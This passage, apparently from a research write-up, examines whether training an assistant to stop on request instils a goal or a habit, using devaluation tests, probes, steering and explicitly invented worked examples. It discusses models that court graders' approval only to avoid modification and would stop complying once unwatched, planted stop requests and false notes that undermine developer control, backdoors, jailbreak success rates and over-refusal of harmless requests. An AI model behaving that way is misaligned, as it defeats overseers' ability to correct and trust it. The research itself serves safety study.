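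A model's earlier training can also affect what it pursues after later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small image-based agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of those agents on a second object to produce another 96. To measure preferences, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 attempts.

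The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fit, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two objects an agent would reach more often. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the two goals had no feature in common. If the goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent valued the new shape much less than it would have otherwise. The same second stage of training could therefore produce different preferences depending on the first stage.

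The first object was absent from the second stage of these runs, so the agents could not learn that it had stopped earning rewards, and the experiment was therefore not a devaluation test. The agents were also far simpler than language models. Still, the experiment suggests that identical deference training could leave two assistants with different reasons for stopping, so a result from one precursor may not apply to another.

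### Training that never shows an outcome

Supervised fine-tuning can teach an assistant to stop without showing what stopping achieves. If every example ends when the assistant stops, the training data contains no outcome to devalue. The model may still predict an outcome based on its pre-training, for example that people check the work of systems they have stopped.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *EVOKE* that training on demonstrations can produce habits even when a model represents the consequences of its actions. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful solutions to household tasks in a text-based game, then built 812 pairs of goals from games not used in training. The goals in each pair shared the same situation, history and available actions, but required different actions. For example, an agent at an online checkout should place the order if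 its goal is to buy now, but return to the basket if its goal is to change the selection.

The fine-tuned model chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.3% for random choice. In more than half of its errors, it chose the action that was right for the other goal. But linear probes could predict the consequences of an action from the model's activations almost perfectly, even before any training on the game. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result: models often choose the worse of two actions even when a probe on their activations identifies the better one.

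Guo and colleagues' method, EVOKE, adds alternative goals to situations the model has reached and trains the model to rank the same actions under each goal. After this training, 6.4% of the model's decisions were correct for a goal other than the one it was given, compared with 10.7% when it was instead trained to imitate the correct actions for the same set of goals. Success in unfamiliar games rose from 60.4% before either kind of training to 84.3% with imitation and 91.8% with EVOKE.

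Changing the goal in the prompt is an easier test than devaluation. EVOKE states the goal in the prompt and checks whether the model's action fits it, so it can't show whether the model would stop taking a trained action whose outcome had lost its value. The poor result after ordinary fine-tuning is still informative, because the model often ignored a new goal that was stated in the prompt.

Developers can check where the assistant's expectation of an outcome comes from by training two more versions on the same demonstrations. In one version, a visible outcome follows each stop. In the other, the outcome appears just as often whether or not the agent stops. If both versions and the original respond equally to devaluation, their sensitivity probably comes from expectations formed in pre-training.

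### A worked example with the deferential assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the assistant in sessions where two actions have visible outcomes. When the assistant stops on request, a reviewer checks its work and reports correcting an error. When it saves a backup before deleting files, a later message shows a user restoring one of the files. Sessions with deletions are much rarer than sessions with stop requests, so the assistant gets far less practice at making backups.

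For the test, the developers freeze the weights and put one of two notes at the start of each session. The first says that the review team has closed and nobody reads stopped sessions. The second says that the backup store has failed and nobody can restore files from it. Neither says what the assistant should do. The stop request arrives when the task is almost finished, which gives the assistant some reason to carry on, and the session ends with its next action. Each model gets 400 sessions with each note. The score is

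sensitivity = 1 − (stop rate when reviews are worthless) / (stop rate when backups are worthless)

A score of 0 means devaluing reviews affected stopping no more than devaluing backups did, and a score of 1 means the assistant never stops once reviews are worthless.

| Model | Stops when backups are worthless | Stops when reviews are worthless | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | 60% | 42% | 0.30 |
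| Matched control, 5,000 steps | 62% | 44% | 0.29 |
| Told copy | 90% | 63% | 0.30 |
| Deference training, 200 steps | 80% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Deference training, 5,000 steps | 90% | 87% | 0.03 |

The precursor already stops less often when reviews are worthless. So does the matched control, which suggests that long training on agent sessions doesn't change this. After 200 steps of deference training, the assistant stops more often, but its sensitivity to whether reviews are worthless is within sampling error of the precursor's. It may be stopping for the same reasons as before, but more readily.

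After 5,000 steps, devaluing reviews lowers the stop rate by only three percentage points, which could be chance with 400 sessions. The told copy stops just as often when reviews still matter, but its stop rate still depends on their value. So reading about the training did not make the precursor insensitive to that value.

The developers then check whether the review note worked on the 5,000-step version. In a separate task, where the assistant can use part of its budget for a review, it chooses one in 70% of sessions with the backup note and 8% with the review note. It also still responds to the value of backups, saving them in 85% of sessions when the store works and 40% when the store has failed. It names a review 96% of the time when asked what follows a stop.

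These results fit the excess habit account, because the assistant has learned the outcome of stopping and became insensitive to its value only after long training. The developers could test that account more directly by silencing a likely pathway from the stop request to the decision to stop. If this raised the sensitivity from 0.03 to 0.28, and silencing random parts of the network had no effect, that would be strong evidence of a habit.

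When stop rates are near 100%, a low sensitivity can hide a large effect. If the stop rate falls from 99.9% to 95%, the sensitivity is only 0.05, but the odds of stopping fall from 999:1 to 19:1. The developers should also report the odds. In the example, the two measures agree, because the odds fall by about half in the precursor and by only a quarter in the 5,000-step version.

Without the silencing result, a sensitivity of 0.03 could have other explanations. The assistant may be pursuing an outcome that the developers did not devalue, just as rats averse to a food may still press the lever to relieve their hunger. For example, it might stop in order to earn a high reward, which the developers could test with documents like those of Højmark and colleagues, or to do what an authorised person wants. That last goal is hard to devalue, because telling the assistant that the person no longer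 cares whether it stops is close to withdrawing the request.

A subject can also be insensitive to devaluation because of what it infers about its situation. Garrett (2023) discusses this possibility in addiction research as latent causal inference. The subject infers which hidden circumstances currently apply, and may treat the devaluation as belonging to a different set of circumstances. Similarly, an assistant that takes the note for part of an artificial test might act as though reviews still happened. Repeating the experiment with the information in documents, and with more realistic sessions, would make this explanation less likely.

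### Why a developer might prefer a habit

A low sensitivity score is not necessarily bad for deference. If the assistant stops only because a review will follow, it has less reason to stop once it concludes that nobody is reviewing its work. In the example, after reading that the review team has closed, the version trained for 200 steps stops in only 52% of sessions, while the version trained for 5,000 steps still stops in 87%. With the 200-step version, anyone who could plant a false note about the closure could weaken the developers' control.

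Højmark and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that seek a grader's approval to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. Such a model may pass every test while graders supervise it, but it has no reason to keep satisfying them once they stop or can no longer affect that objective.

But the wrong cue can trigger a habit. In the ShutdownMod experiments, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of the planted stop requests. A habit might also fail to appear when a genuine request uses unfamiliar wording.

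An assistant that valued deference for its own sake would also keep stopping after the review team closed. Its sensitivity would be as low as that of an assistant that stops out of habit, but it might handle unfamiliar requests better. Developers who want the assistant to stop whether or not a review follows should therefore also test it with genuine requests to stop in new wording, and with familiar wording from people who have no authority over it.

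## Combining the measurements, and whether any of them separates goals from habits

A developer who runs all of these tests on one model will probably find that the change is shallow in some senses and deep in others. Such mixed results are hard to turn into a verdict that someone else can use.

### Three training methods on three models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, took several kinds of measurement on the same set of models. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The three training methods were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the results for Gemma. The last column covers harmless requests designed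 to provoke refusals.

| Training of Gemma-2-9B | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks contribute to refusal. In Gemma, both ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly over the tested components. Yet WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time against one model and 3.4% against the other, so spreading refusal across components does not guarantee that it will withstand attacks. The measure is also noisy for these two models. When the researchers resampled the prompts,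 the component rankings had average correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39.

Two ways of finding the important layers also gave different results. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, the swaps had the largest effects at layers 27 to 40. But pushing the activations towards refusal cut successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points at layers 22 to 26, compared with 5.8 points at the later layers.

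Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method met all three of their conditions: refusal dispersed over many components, steering towards safety that preserves capability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. Their individual measurements are more convincing than this conclusion. They fault ORPO on the second condition because it refuses too many harmless requests, but Gemma's accuracy on general knowledge questions after ORPO stayed at 45% to 47% under steering, so ORPO meets the condition as they define it. They fault training with reasoning for making answers longer, which is not one of the conditions. The first and third conditions also conflict almost by definition, because an edit to one component can't do much if dozens contribute equally.

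The comparison between methods has limits too. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it trained on 11,179 prompts while the other methods trained on about 20,000. Between two runs of the same ORPO checkpoint, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Writing the verdict

Anyone who calls a change shallow or deep should specify which sense they mean. Another developer can check the claim "the change is easy to reverse" or "the change affects only the first few tokens", but "the change is shallow" could mean either. A result that also appears in the matched control should not count as evidence about the trained behaviour.

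The table shows these rules applied to the deferential assistant after 5,000 steps of training. All the numbers are invented, and the devaluation figures are the ones from the earlier example.

| Measurement | Result | Control | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after an ignored request | Stops in 14% of sessions resumed 100 tokens after the request | Precursor: 13% | Training affected mainly the first decision after the request | Whether later activations still carry the request |
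| Layer profile | Activations differ most in the last quarter of the layers | Matched control: same profile | Nothing specific to deference | Which layers stopping needs |
| Rank of the weight update | Stable rank is 5% of the maximum | Matched control: 5% | Nothing specific to deference | How many directions stopping needs |
| Activation stitching | Stopping disappears at 80% depth, and appears at 80% in the reverse sweep | Noise of the same size: no effect | The change depends on a late layer | What that layer does |
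| Probe for the assessment | 71% of stop requests classed as obstacles | Precursor: 73% | The assessment is mostly unchanged | Whether the model uses what the probe detects |
| Opposed training | The old stop rate returns after 60 steps | Harmless trait: 55 steps | Deference is easy to reverse, like other recent training | Whether traces of the training remain |
| Outcome devaluation | Sensitivity of 0.03 | Precursor: 0.30; matched control: 0.29 | Stopping hardly depends on the value of a review | Whether stopping serves some other goal |

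The developers could then write:

Deference training changed a late step between the assistant's assessment of a stop request and its action. The assistant still represents most stop requests as obstacles. If it ignores a request at first, it rarely stops later. About 60 steps of training in the opposite direction undo the change, as they would a harmless trait. Whether a review follows no longer has much effect on whether the assistant stops.

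Developers could act on each sentence. For example, if the assistant rarely recovers after ignoring a request, they could add training sessions in which it stops late.

Two measurements of the same property sometimes contradict each other. Suppose stitching suggested an output gate, but the probe classified stop requests as obstacles in the precursor and as legitimate instructions in the assistant. The probe might be detecting the coming decision to stop rather than the assessment behind it. To test this, the developers could reset the assistant's activations along the probe's direction to the precursor's values. If the assistant still stopped, the difference the probe found would not be what makes it stop. Until they run that experiment, the developers should report both results and treat the question as open.

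### A habit and a goal with the same score

Only the last measurement in the table, the devaluation test, addresses whether the assistant has learned a goal or a habit. Devaluation tests are hard to run, but none of the other measurements can replace them, because for each one it's possible to construct a habit and a goal that would give the same result.

| Result | A habit that would produce it | A goal that would produce it |
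|---|---|---|
| The change affects only the first tokens after the request | The wording of the request triggers the stop command at once | The model predicts a review while reading the request, so its first token already reflects the decision |
| The change depends on a late layer | The layer links the wording to the stop command | The layer gives more weight to an expected review that earlier layers already represented |
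| The update has rank 1 | The update detects the wording and pushes towards stopping | The update detects an expected review that the model values and pushes towards stopping |
| The internal assessment changed | The model classes the wording as a legitimate instruction and obeys all of those | The model classes the request as a chance to have its errors corrected, and stops while it values that |
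| A few steps of training reverse the change | The steps weaken the link from wording to action | The steps lower the value of a review |

A rank-1 update changes a layer's output by (a · x)b, where x is the input. In both versions b pushes towards stopping, and the two updates can have the same size, rank and layer. They differ only in a, which determines how strongly each input triggers that push, and size, rank and layer don't measure this. Rank may not even show whether a model has learned a preference. In Altaf's experiments, real and half-swapped preferences gave almost the same stable rank.

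Goals and habits differ in what happens when the outcome loses its value. Most measurements in this table don't change that value, so they can't show what would happen if it changed. Reversal training might lower it, but the number of steps needed doesn't show whether the training lowered the value or weakened a habit instead.

The other measurements could still be statistically linked to whether a model has learned a goal or a habit. Perhaps habits revert later than goals on average, or need fewer directions. To find out, researchers would need a few dozen models with known sensitivity to devaluation, some trained briefly and some at length. They would then check whether any other measurement predicts that sensitivity in models left out of the fit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives a reason to expect a weak link. It argues that systems directed at the same goal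 can work in radically different ways, and that a goal need not be fully encoded inside the system, because the environment partly defines it.

Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural tests with probes for an agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans over several steps. They can then check whether the agent's actions make sense given what it represents. This check is more informative than behavioural tests alone, but a habit learned in the same surroundings will usually fit the agent's beliefs too.

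### A backdoor and a change of character

A backdoor is a clear example of a habit, because a trigger phrase produces a fixed behaviour whatever its consequences. Emergent misalignment is a much broader change. If reversion depth separated habits from goals, it should at least clearly separate these two.

In Sharma and Trivedi's experiments, emergent misalignment almost vanished at about 40% depth, while the TinyLlama backdoor lasted to about 55%. A second backdoor, which made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse whenever the trigger appeared, faded gradually and came close to zero only past 70%. The backdoors are deeper than emergent misalignment if late reversion means that a change is robust, but shallower if it means that the change is an output gate.

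These cases are too few to show which of the two readings is right. The models differ in size and family, and the backdoor in a small Qwen model had already disappeared by about 40% depth. The result also depends on the procedure. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the prompt's activations in the smaller misaligned model, the misalignment returned beyond about 65% depth. It is also unclear whether emergent misalignment is a goal or a large collection of habits, because these experiments did not make any outcome worthless to the misaligned models.

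### Changing the represented value of an outcome

A more direct approach is to find where the model represents the value of an outcome, change that representation and see whether the action changes. This would be a devaluation test without a message in the prompt that the model could treat as an instruction.

To test for a goal, the edit has to change the value of the outcome, not of the action. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, so setting its value for the left lever to zero would make it switch levers at once, even though it had learned a habit. Switching after that kind of edit is therefore not evidence of a goal.

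Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a score to each task to best explain the choices. A linear probe on the activations then predicted the scores of unseen tasks with a correlation of 0.87. When they added the probe's direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's, the probability of choosing the task with the added direction rose to about 0.99. With the signs reversed, it fell to about 0.01. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

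This is strong evidence that the direction can control choices in that model. But Qwen-3.5-122B showed no comparable swing, even though the probe predicted its preferences better (correlation 0.94). Gilg and colleagues also found several unrelated directions that predicted preferences, so they don't claim theirs is the only one. The options were tasks to perform, so the direction could equally represent the stored value of an action or the value of its results.

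### A signal for being on the right track

Other directions that researchers call "value" seem to represent something else. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) built one for Qwen3-8B from 300 synthetic conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. Using the first paragraph after the model had worked out the rule, the researchers subtracted the average activation before the token that satisfied the rule from the average activation after it.

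The direction also tracked success in other settings. On competition mathematics problems, activations along it fell just before the model backtracked with words such as "Wait". Steering towards higher value made the model backtrack less and express more confidence, and steering towards lower value had the opposite effect.

Fine-tuning could change this signal. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 models, each to pick a particular word from a list. The preferred word scored highest along the direction in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. Using the preferred word in a programming task also led the models to write fewer explanatory comments, as steering them towards higher value had done.

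However, when the researchers raised an option's value on the tokens that named it in the prompt, the model did not choose it more often. They suggest that the direction reflects how confident the model is in its own course, not how desirable the word is. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, a similar edit almost completely controlled the choice. Because a direction's name doesn't reliably describe what it does, developers need to test whether each direction changes the model's choices.

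A confidence signal is a poor target for a devaluation test. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* warns that steering along a similar direction may make a model falsely believe it has succeeded. If the deferential assistant carried on after such an edit, it might still value reviews as much as before but have concluded that its work didn't need one.

### Removing the direction after reinforcement learning

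Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* tested both claims in a text maze, where a wind inevitably carries the agent to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message announces the destination three steps in advance. The researchers found a direction in Qwen3-4B that distinguishes good from bad outcomes. Pushing the activations along it by a natural amount changed 3.8% of the agent's moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions.

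They then removed the direction at three layers and measured how much the announcement still affected the agent's next move. The measure was the total variation distance between its move probabilities after a good and a bad announcement:

distance = ½ Σ |P(move | good) − P(move | bad)|

The sum runs over the four possible moves. A distance of 0 means the announcement makes no difference, and a distance of 1 means the agent never makes the same move in both cases.

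| Model | Distance with the direction intact | Distance with it removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before maze training | 0.2387 | 0.2345 | 1.8% |
| After maze training | 0.1125 | 0.0908 | 19.3% |

Before training, the model could respond to the direction but hardly depended on it. Reinforcement learning in the maze made the model depend on it more, and removing random directions had no similar effect. The percentages exaggerate the change somewhat, because the announcement affected the trained model less than half as much to begin with. In absolute terms, the reduction grew about fivefold, from 0.0042 to 0.0217.

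This is the nearest result to a mechanistic sign that training tied behaviour to a represented value, but it doesn't show that the agent had acquired a goal:

- About 80% of the announcement's effect remained after the removal. It may have travelled through other layers or earlier tokens.
- The agent could not avoid the wind, so the experiment contained no action that brought the outcome about.
- The direction depends on how the agent learned of the outcome. Replacing the announcement in the transcript with its opposite, while leaving the landing report alone, slightly reversed the difference between good and bad outcomes before training. After training, it still removed 70% of the difference.
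- The comparison before and after training rests on a single training run.

The training followed the method of *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026), which rewards models for reaching one neutral emoji in a maze and punishes them for reaching another. Han and colleagues found that their training used a direction the model already had. Steering along it changed confidence, expressed mood and refusals, even in a model that had never seen the maze. In a later comment, Han doubted that the trained model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team had not studied this rigorously. Rewards may therefore strengthen a general signal that things are going well without making the model value the rewarded outcome elsewhere.

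### A value test for the deferential assistant

The deferential assistant would allow a better test, because its action has an outcome of its own: a reviewer checks the work after it stops. The developers could proceed as follows:

1. Find a direction that predicts which outcomes the assistant chooses in tasks without stop requests, such as whether it spends part of its budget on a review or on a backup.
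2. Put the same neutral description of reviews and backups at the start of every session. Lower the value along this direction only on the tokens that describe reviews.
3. Check that the assistant now spends less on reviews in a separate task, but still predicts that a review follows a stop and can still tell whether its work has succeeded.
4. Measure how often it stops on request.
5. Repeat the test with a random direction, with the edit on the tokens that describe backups, and on the precursor and the matched control.

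If the edit makes the assistant spend less on reviews but doesn't change its stop rate, that is evidence of a habit, or of a goal other than obtaining a review. If it changes neither, the direction was probably the wrong one, and the test provides no evidence about deference.

The developers can also check the method against the ordinary devaluation results. An edit that lowers the value of reviews should reduce stopping in the version trained for 200 steps, which still responded to ordinary devaluation, and have little effect in the version trained for 5,000. If both versions responded equally, the edit would probably be changing something other than the value of a review, such as the assistant's general willingness to stop.
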